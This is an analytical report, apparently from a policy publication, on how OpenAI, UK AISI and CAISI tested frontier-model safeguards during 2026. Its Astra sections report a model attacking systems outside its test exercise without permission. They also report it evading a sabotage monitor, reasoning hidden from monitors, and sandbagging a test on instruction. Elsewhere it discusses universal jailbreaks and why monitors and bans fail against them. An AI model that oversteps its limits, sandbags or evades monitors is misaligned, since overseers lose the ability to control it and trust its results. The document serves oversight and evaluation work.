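Two or three working days of failed attacks would therefore have been decent evidence that the repairs had made new jailbreaks harder to find. The testing needed could be much shorter or longer, because a single six-hour search is a poor estimate of the average time to find a jailbreak. Retrying the old jailbreak would have been even quicker. Unless the configuration problem was very slow to fix, OpenAI could have had much better evidence by delaying the launch for about a week.

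OpenAI could also have arranged a retest after launch and published the result. CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 by attacking the released product. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card on April 24, but the update added information about safeguards for developers who build on the model and did not report a retest.

### GPT-5.6 and the jailbreaks in every round

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI first released it on June 26 to a small group of trusted partners. The US government had asked for this limited start, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI judged the safeguards "sufficient for the preview period" and said it planned a general release in the coming weeks. The card's section on safeguards does not mention UK AISI.

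The general release followed on July 9. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing so far. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. The testers often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as usual on public hacking benchmarks. The testers again had deep access, including live feedback from the classifiers.

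OpenAI and others tested the safeguards in several ways before the general release:

| Tester | Effort | Result | Position at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Several rounds with deep access | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" them; UK AISI expects to find similar ones |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | More than a month, with similar access | OpenAI does not give the number of findings | OpenAI had mitigated all of them |
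| OpenAI's automated search | More than 700,000 GPU-hours | The best universal jailbreak solved 10% of tasks on a cybersecurity benchmark | The same jailbreak solved none after repairs |

OpenAI says it "worked to" mitigate UK AISI's jailbreaks, which doesn't necessarily mean it succeeded. Its wording about the private testers' findings is less cautious. The difference may just be loose drafting, but the jailbreaks in the first row may not all have stopped working by July 9.

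The automated search used about 80 years of computing time on a single chip. OpenAI ran its best attack on the CyberGym benchmark to see whether the jailbreak weakened the model's abilities. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. Against this attack, OpenAI's early safeguards cut the success rate to 10.0%, and the repaired ones cut it to zero. But UK AISI's experts found other universal jailbreaks within hours, so the automated search had evidently not found them all.

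UK AISI had no reported configuration problem this time, but the card still contains no result for a version with all the repairs. The process itself can cause this, because someone has to attack each repaired version, which may lead to another repair. The cycle ends with a tested final configuration only if the testers find nothing in the last round or the developer launches with a known flaw. OpenAI stopped after a repair, before the testers had completed a round without finding a universal jailbreak.

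UK AISI published a separate blog post on GPT-5.5, but no title on its blog up to October 26 mentions GPT-5.6. OpenAI revised the online GPT-5.6 card in August to add tests of another kind of attack, but left the passage on UK AISI unchanged and did not add a retest.

In the same month, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and of Luna, the smallest model in the family. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes the set of safeguards as unchanged. However, some of GPT-5.6's classifiers read patterns inside the model as it works, and OpenAI has to train and tune them separately for each model. Keeping the same kinds of safeguards therefore doesn't guarantee the same protection after the model changes.

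Outside testers may also have to trust the developer about which version they have. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a version "stated to be the representative launch candidate". That version refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90% with help from safeguards outside the model. SecureBio had tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters off. If it did the same here, the 66% measures only one layer of the public release's protection.

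### How OpenAI still reached "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI says its internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and "the company's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for general release. OpenAI does not publish the SAG's reasoning, but the system card contains the main parts of the company's argument.

One part of OpenAI's argument concerns what an attacker could achieve even with a jailbreak. OpenAI worries most about three kinds of cyberattack: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking. It argues that the groups who might attempt these lack enough skill, money, staff or equipment, and that GPT-5.6 does not necessarily remove those obstacles. In OpenAI's tests, Sol could find vulnerabilities and produce parts of an attack, but could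 not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself. UK AISI's jailbreaks don't contradict this, because they only give an attacker access to abilities the model already has.

OpenAI's High rating still means it considers those abilities dangerous enough to need safeguards. OpenAI also wants to stop small groups with moderate skills from attacking large numbers of poorly defended systems, which would take a much less capable model than breaking into a bank.

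Another part of the argument is that serious cyberattacks take many steps, so safeguards have many chances to stop them. OpenAI expects an attacker to need dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. In its deliberately difficult tests, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of dangerous cyber content. Suppose that it missed each dangerous exchange independently, with probability 0.194. The chance of getting ten in a row past it would be

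0.194^10 ≈ 0.00000008

or less than one in ten million. But a universal jailbreak breaks the assumption of independence. A method that fools the monitor once will probably fool it again, and in the extreme case the chance of ten successes is as high as the chance of one. OpenAI recognises this, which is why it concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work on a single task. UK AISI kept finding the kind that OpenAI considers most dangerous, and used some of them to complete long tasks.

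OpenAI also made the filters stricter. It reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, with some inconvenience to legitimate users. That figure covers only what the filters block, so it gives little information about attackers who know how to get around them. The monitor's measured performance did not improve between the preview and the general release. It caught 81.6% of dangerous cyber content in the June card and 80.6% in the July one, a difference too small to mean much. OpenAI does not identify any other improvement that might have persuaded the SAG that the safeguards were ready for general release.

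OpenAI also considers the benefits of broad access. It believes that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders a chance to repair their systems before models improve further. This is a serious reason to accept more risk and release the model, especially if a rival will soon offer similar abilities to attackers, but it should not count as evidence that the safeguards work.

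OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" finding one. UK AISI's experts often needed only hours, but they had skills and information that ordinary attackers lack. Finding one could still take ordinary attackers considerable time and effort, but OpenAI does not estimate how long they would need.

### Should the developer decide?

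In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026), Shakeel Hashim argues that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer should make this decision. He objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the updated safeguards worked, though he accepts that they may have and does not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. He argues that outside testing is of limited use if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe to release and the company has no obligation to listen to them.

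Better testing arrangements could solve the verification problem and still leave the release decision with OpenAI. GPT-5.6 is therefore a better example for Hashim than GPT-5.5, the model he was writing about. UK AISI completed several rounds of tests on GPT-5.6, the results were bad, and OpenAI still made the release decision alone. It might have done the same after a complete test of GPT-5.5.

Yet if someone other than OpenAI made the decision, they would still need a standard for making it. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its *Trends Report*, so a rule against releasing any model with one would have blocked them all. Hashim does not propose a standard or say who should apply it. OpenAI's card does not record any view from UK AISI on whether GPT-5.6 should wait. A tester can expect to find more jailbreaks and still think the release is worth the risk.

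The reply to Hashim is that a jailbreak is only one step towards harm. Monitoring can catch the attacker, bans can interrupt the work, and vetting can limit the most dangerous help to approved users. Hashim grants that monitoring and bans add some security. The reply is persuasive if these safeguards work independently, because an attacker then has to defeat several of them at once.

In OpenAI's system, vetted access is only partly separate from the monitor. The public and vetted users get the same underlying model, and OpenAI uses the monitor to block dangerous help that only vetted users are allowed to get. A jailbreak that gets past the monitor may therefore give other users that help too. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview more strongly, because it did not let the general public use the model at all.

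Bans also depend partly on monitoring systems flagging suspicious accounts. An attack the monitor does not detect may go unflagged, although OpenAI has other automated systems that look for patterns across conversations. Bans are harder to enforce when people reach the model through another company's product. OpenAI lets those companies label each end user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against a single person, but it describes the label as optional. Without the label, OpenAI may have to choose between tolerating the attacker and restricting the whole business.

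These dependencies weaken the reply but don't defeat it. As OpenAI argued for GPT-5, an attacker may set off many flags while developing a jailbreak. If someone detects or reports a jailbreak, OpenAI's rapid response team may also fix it before many people can use it.

### What evidence would decide

The most useful test would give independent experts ordinary accounts on the final configuration, with bans enabled and no access to the monitor's reasoning. The experts would record how long they took to develop a universal jailbreak and how many accounts they lost. UK AISI's tests cannot measure either under these conditions because its testers had deep access, and OpenAI does not report whether bans were active during those tests.

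A second, less skilled group could then use the finished jailbreak from new accounts to try to complete harmful tasks on a closed test network. If OpenAI caught nearly all of these testers early, that would justify much more confidence in its layered safeguards, even though a jailbreak existed. If most of the testers finished unnoticed, OpenAI could no longer rely on the jailbreak being hard to invent.

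OpenAI could also publish how many universal jailbreaks it learned of in the months after release, how long each one worked, and whether its own monitoring or an outsider found it first. It could do this without describing any attack. A low number would be reassuring only if the monitoring was good, since the count would leave out jailbreaks nobody detected.

None of this would fully answer Hashim, because his objection is partly about who has the right to impose a risk on the public. But part of it can be tested. OpenAI could give an independent panel the full Safeguards Report before launch and ask for a verdict without revealing the SAG's recommendation. If the panel and the SAG agreed over many releases, including some rejections, it would matter less in practice which of them decided. If the panel often wanted to wait when OpenAI wanted to launch, Hashim's case would be much stronger.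 Both would need the same standard, set in advance, such as a minimum number of hours or lost accounts. Otherwise, they might disagree only about what "sufficient" means.

### Retesting in later releases

OpenAI began to retest old jailbreaks more systematically with its next major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) describes regression tests, which repeat earlier attacks to check that they no longer work. It also describes new rounds of automated red-teaming and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

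That gap may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI writes in the system card that it designed its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to beat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. To make the comparison fairer, it took half the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used in Astra's training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted over several exchanges. But OpenAI ran both kinds of test without the public product's filters and other protections, so neither measures how well that product resists attacks.

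The GPT-5.5 card does not report whether UK AISI's jailbreak still worked at launch. Regression tests would have shown whether it did, but not whether a new attack would succeed, which the card also leaves open. For later models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, readers can check whether an independent team searched for new jailbreaks on the released version, and how long it searched after the last repair.

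## Astra: OpenAI's first model rated Critical

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It released the model two days later. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 did not specify what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model. OpenAI had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified them, and had expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. It had not finished the update when it released Astra.

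The framework requires sufficient safeguards for High models before release, and for Critical models during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release them. This is because a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself might do so from inside the company. OpenAI's models had already attacked Hugging Face from a test environment in July, though Astra was not one of them.

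### From warning to release in four weeks

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It promised more testing and slower development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

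On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models it meant to release. Separately, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. The new controls required 20% more computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

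Whether this was the halt that the framework required is debatable. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training related to Astra. OpenAI also stopped any work that broke its new internal rules until staff had fixed it, but it kept testing the model. It could argue that the halt clause never fully applied, because it had already chosen the safeguards when it found Astra to be Critical on September 1. That reading would let a developer keep working on a model that it only suspects is Critical, when its safeguards may be least ready. OpenAI had been more cautious with ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High without waiting for definitive evidence.

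The restricted phase of the release was short. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that the model would go first to "a limited set of organizations" and reach paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says the early access was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days is little time to repair large systems. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to move quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream.

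### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts, who gave Astra the source code of widely used software, including a browser and an operating-system kernel, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. For the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave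 it privileges it should not have had.

Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.5, found less evidence of dangerous capability than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges of the hardest type in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI therefore gave Astra a more serious rating than Irregular's results alone would support. It could have argued that a browser and a kernel are not "many" systems, and it deserves credit for not doing so. A Critical rating may help sell a model to companies that want the strongest cyber defence, but it also brought costs and delays.

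### The safeguards and the evidence for them

In August, OpenAI said it was introducing isolated test environments and monitoring for risky actions by all its AI agents, according to a news story posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI described the fuller set of safeguards on September 1 and 3. The public therefore learned which safeguards OpenAI thought a Critical model needed at almost the same time as it learned that Astra had them.

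The safeguards address the risk that someone will use Astra for a serious cyberattack and the risk that Astra will carry out an attack nobody asked for. OpenAI's system card gives some evidence for each of the main protections.

| Protection | Evidence in the system card | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters for ordinary users | Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a demonstration exploit | The tasks represented defensive work, not attempts to jailbreak the model |
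| Vetted access for security professionals | Astra completed 92% of the same kind of task for this group | An attacker who took over a vetted account could get this help |
| Monitoring for misuse | The monitor that makes the final check performed about as well as GPT-5.5's | Astra can do more damage with whatever the monitor misses |
| Monitoring for harmful actions by Astra itself | In simulated sabotage that OpenAI had requested, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alarm | Astra can act before the monitor intervenes, and one of OpenAI's programming interfaces lacks this monitoring |
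| Isolation inside OpenAI | Astra broke 10 of 22 test targets, which resembled software in OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI says further layers of protection surround the real software |

The third row is the most surprising, because a monitor that misses the same share of dangerous content is less protective when the model behind it is more dangerous. OpenAI evidently relied on other improvements to compensate, especially training Astra to resist jailbreaks and refuse more requests from suspicious accounts. Those improvements may have been enough, but the card includes no estimate of how much risk remained with all the protections working together.

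In OpenAI's tests, neither old cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a working exploit on its chosen benchmark. But its searches for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these but once again had not finished testing them when it published the card.

### What outside testers examined

Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on. They could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required obtaining help that OpenAI's policies forbid without badly weakening the model's abilities. The result is encouraging, but as with GPT-5.5, OpenAI does not name the organisations or say how many hours they spent. OpenAI's internal team also found jailbreaks that the four organisations did not report, perhaps because it had better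 access or had fixed them before the organisations could find them.

The card contains no results from UK AISI on Astra's protections against misuse. This is a serious gap, because UK AISI had beaten OpenAI's previous safeguards more clearly than any other outside group, finding universal cyber jailbreaks in every reported round of testing on GPT-5.6. UK AISI may have attacked Astra's filters without OpenAI mentioning it.

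UK AISI tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission by giving it very hard simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 attempts. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so UK AISI could not tell how it would behave in a real one.

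The institute also found that Astra could do much more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing down its reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. It measured the difficulty, expressed in minutes, of mathematics problems each model could solve half the time in this way. Astra scored 30.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.6. UK AISI did not complete its tests of how this would affect monitoring Astra on longer tasks.

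Other outside results had similar limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. It warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but it is in biology, where OpenAI rated Astra High rather than Critical.

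OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that is awkward for it. It told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably" if Astra did this covertly. There is no sign that Astra has done so unprompted, but OpenAI's finding that Astra is below Critical in biology depends on test scores that the model could deliberately keep low.

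### The approval

OpenAI's leadership approved the safeguards for a public launch in the usual way, after a recommendation from the SAG. The system card summarises the internal Safeguards Report but does not include the date of the recommendation, any conditions the group set or any disagreement among its members. It also does not mention whether the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the release.

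OpenAI says even less about how safeguards were judged before launch. The framework requires sufficient safeguards during a Critical model's development, so somebody should have judged the internal protections as well as the public ones. The card describes the internal protections at some length, but the only judgment it reports is about the launch.

The internal protections described in the card include stronger network isolation for riskier research, with controls meant to keep a compromised system off the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. The incident suggests that OpenAI had not fully solved how to contain models during development, which is the part of the standard that applies only at Critical. It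 does not show that the released version of Astra was unsafe, since different protections cover customers' use.

### Safety cases and reviews between stages

During this second pause, on September 28, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so the first judgement would come during training rather than at release. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents of model misbehaviour.

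A developer writing a safety case must do more than list protections and test scores. For Astra, the main claim might be that public release adds little to the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. Staff would divide this into smaller claims, such as that attackers cannot reliably jailbreak the model and that OpenAI would catch those who did. They would then give evidence for each and explain why together they support the main claim. A reviewer could see that the argument about catching attackers depends on a monitor no better than GPT-5.5's, and ask what makes up for it. The system card contains much of the evidence for such an argument but doesn't assemble it into one.

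OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected complexity. That doubt is reasonable, since OpenAI had no earlier Critical model to learn from, whereas aircraft engineers can draw on decades of failures in similar machines.

By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before staff could use a research model and another before release. During research, the main protection is an isolated environment. Once staff begin to use a model, OpenAI relies mainly on alignment tests and close monitoring, and at public release it adds protections against large-scale misuse. Frontier training had resumed without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

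Staged reviews fix a weakness in the older process, which focused on the launch. By the time a model is ready to launch, it may have been in use inside the company for weeks, and customers may be waiting for it. An early review can stop the work while stopping is still fairly easy. It will help only if the reviewers have the authority to hold a model back and do not answer to the people who want it to advance.

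The promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could settle who has that authority. On September 28, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and it is unclear whether the company has since replaced the 2025 version. The SAG kept its usual role in Astra's release, but a new framework could also make it responsible for the earlier reviews, or assign them to someone else.

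### Did the standard have to come last?

The Michael Dukakis Institute, which campaigns for public oversight of AI, accepts that OpenAI disclosed "unusually well" but objects that OpenAI created the scale, set the Critical threshold and did the assessment itself. Within four weeks of its first warning, OpenAI had also decided what safeguards a Critical model needed, built and tested them, and found them sufficient.

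OpenAI argues that it had to learn about the model before it could protect people from it. Using Astra internally shaped the safeguards for the public release, including the new monitoring for harmful actions by the model. A detailed standard from April 2025 would probably have missed some of what mattered. It might have required better filters against criminals but barely covered a model that attacks other people's software to finish an exercise.

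This is a good reason to choose the protections late, but it doesn't justify waiting to decide how well they must work. Even without knowing which filters would turn out best, OpenAI could have announced on August 7 how many hours of expert attack the safeguards had to survive, which outside group would carry out the attack, and what result would delay the launch.

The order matters because a company that has seen the results can, even without meaning to, settle on a standard that they meet. Take again the invented strict judge who passes 95% of good safeguards and 20% of bad ones. Suppose that a company can choose among three equally strict standards after the tests, and that their errors are unrelated. Bad safeguards will then meet at least one of them with probability

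1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 0.49

An outsider who was 70% confident in the safeguards should become about 83% confident after hearing that they passed, compared with 92% if OpenAI had fixed one standard in advance. Nothing suggests that OpenAI deliberately chose a standard because it was easy to pass, but it didn't publish one in advance that would let an outsider rule this out.

OpenAI's work on biology also weakens its defence, because it is preparing for Critical there before a model reaches that level. It has held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, is developing four detailed scenarios, and has begun listing possible safeguards. It has also set provisional pass marks for some of its tests of dangerous ability, with advice from 14 outside experts, and expects to revise them as it learns more. It could set provisional pass marks for safeguards in the same way.

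OpenAI has since proposed that developers agree on thresholds together and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which became harder with Astra. The proposal does not yet set the threshold or the requirements for passing. If developers settled both before their next models were ready, OpenAI would no longer be writing the standard alone, though it might still judge whether its own models meet it.

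## US testing through CAISI and who sees the results

American agencies also test frontier models, mainly through CAISI. Most of this testing seems to measure how dangerous a model could be rather than whether its safeguards hold. During 2026 the government moved much of the process out of public view, so outsiders now have little way of knowing which of the two a given test measured.

### A small office in the Commerce Department

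CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The department created it in November 2023, under President Biden, as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from its name and changed its mission. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Lutnick's promise that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The renamed office was to evaluate and enhance American AI innovation while ensuring that the systems met national security standards. It therefore both promotes and tests the industry, a conflict that UK AISI also has.

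Congress gave CAISI $10 million of NIST's $1.85 billion last year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from members of Congress for full funding of NIST's AI work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The administration wants to add $17 million for AI at NIST in the 2027 budget, partly to expand CAISI, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026).

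CAISI doesn't depend on developers for money, but it does depend on the White House, which in April 2026 removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. Chris Fall replaced him. The office still has well-regarded technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. However, neither the companies nor the rest of the government is legally required to listen to them.

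CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The 2024 agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

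On May 5, 2026, CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Many of these experts come through TRAINS, a taskforce whose members include the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without saying why, Transformer reported.

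### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

Developers often provide CAISI with models that have "reduced or removed safeguards", in NIST's words, so that it can thoroughly evaluate national security abilities and risks. OpenAI tests its own models' abilities in much the same way.

But a test like this says nothing about how hard the refusals are to get past. Suppose that a model without safeguards completes 60% of a set of harmful tasks. One developer wraps it in safeguards that attackers beat on 2% of attempts, and another uses safeguards that they beat half the time. If a successful jailbreak leaves the model's abilities intact, attackers will complete

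0.60 × 0.02 = 1.2% of the tasks in the first case, and 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% in the second.

CAISI's result would be 60% for both. Only an attack on the safeguards themselves could tell the two products apart.

If a capability test shows that a model can't do anything dangerous without safeguards, then any safeguards are good enough. This is the only case where the test is sufficient by itself. If the model does well, the test shows how much depends on the safeguards, but someone still has to test them.

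NIST does not break down its 40 or more evaluations by type, so nobody outside the government and the companies can say what share covered safeguards. The clearest public example of a safeguard test is from 2025, when CAISI worked with UK AISI to attack several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. CAISI also found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that year, but they put users at risk and had little to do with users misusing the product. It has also published research on security weaknesses in the open models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

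The 2026 system cards contain even less. Transformer compared OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models and found that they listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out, or it may have been measuring the models' abilities rather than looking for vulnerabilities. Safeguard testing is most likely a real but minor part of CAISI's work. This inference rests on what the companies and NIST chose to mention, and a single published table of evaluations could show that it is wrong.

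### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a second testing channel, led by the security agencies. An earlier draft would have given them 90 days with each new model, but Trump postponed it hours before the White House was due to announce the signing, CyberScoop (2026) reported. The final version allows them up to 30 days.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce two things. One was a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The other was a voluntary framework under which developers could:

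- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to require developers to get a licence or clearance before releasing a model, so formally the developer still decides whether to release it.

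The order covers only one danger, cyberattacks, and only one of the two kinds of test. Its section on frontier models doesn't mention jailbreaks or protections against misuse, such as filters. Agencies could test these protections anyway, and the unpublished framework may include such tests, but the order doesn't require them. The section doesn't mention CAISI either, though Transformer cites reports that CAISI will be "crucial" to the new standards. The Commerce Department has a consulting role through the director of NIST.

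The timing is also a problem for testing safeguards. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Developers keep adjusting filters until launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, so agencies that finish testing before partners get access will probably not have seen the final configuration. This matters much less for tests of hacking ability, because a model's hacking ability usually changes little in the last few weeks before launch.

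The Congressional Research Service lists other ways the arrangement could miss something. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted CAISI. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the article, Amrith Ramkumar's "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", in a footnote. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's unnamed sources said that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect.

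Some later versions of this claim go further. The sources described only a pause in publishing, tied to the order, and two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July that its testing and research had continued. The claim is also less certain than it seems from the later coverage, much of which may rely on the same article. It is unclear whether the pause ended when the government finished the framework in August.

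Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on June 30 in response to the reports. His letter, included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), supports the NSA's new role and accepts that foreign adversaries might try to steal American technology. But Budd argued that published findings help researchers and other testers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe models. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and CAISI to publish what it could.

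The pause probably took away little public information about American safeguards, because CAISI had published little about them. When it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's protections in 2025, it left it to the companies to publish the details. The larger loss is that CAISI could have started publishing such results itself, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5 in April.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

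The US government showed in June that it could stop a release without a licensing law. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before they returned. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the general release of GPT-5.6 in July.

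CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's evaluations had little effect. Neither account identifies a test the models failed or a standard they later met. The episode is strong evidence that the White House can overrule a developer, but it gives almost no indication of whether Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient in June or sufficient afterwards.

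### A framework for participants only

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official did not immediately explain which metrics the tests would use or how the government would report the results. On August 4, staff reviewed the document with a larger group of companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

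The government is withholding several things, for different reasons:

| Part of the process | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for hacking ability | Classified under the order | Agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified, according to Axios | Agencies; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Framework for sharing models | Not classified under the order, but unpublished | Participating companies |
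| CAISI's reports on models | Publication reportedly paused in June | Unclear |

Asked about the third row, the White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world", in a post that Forlini quotes. The Next Web argued that secret thresholds and a government preview are in practice a gate that companies can't publicly challenge. A developer might well hesitate to treat the process as optional after what happened to Mythos 5.

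### The request to test before the British

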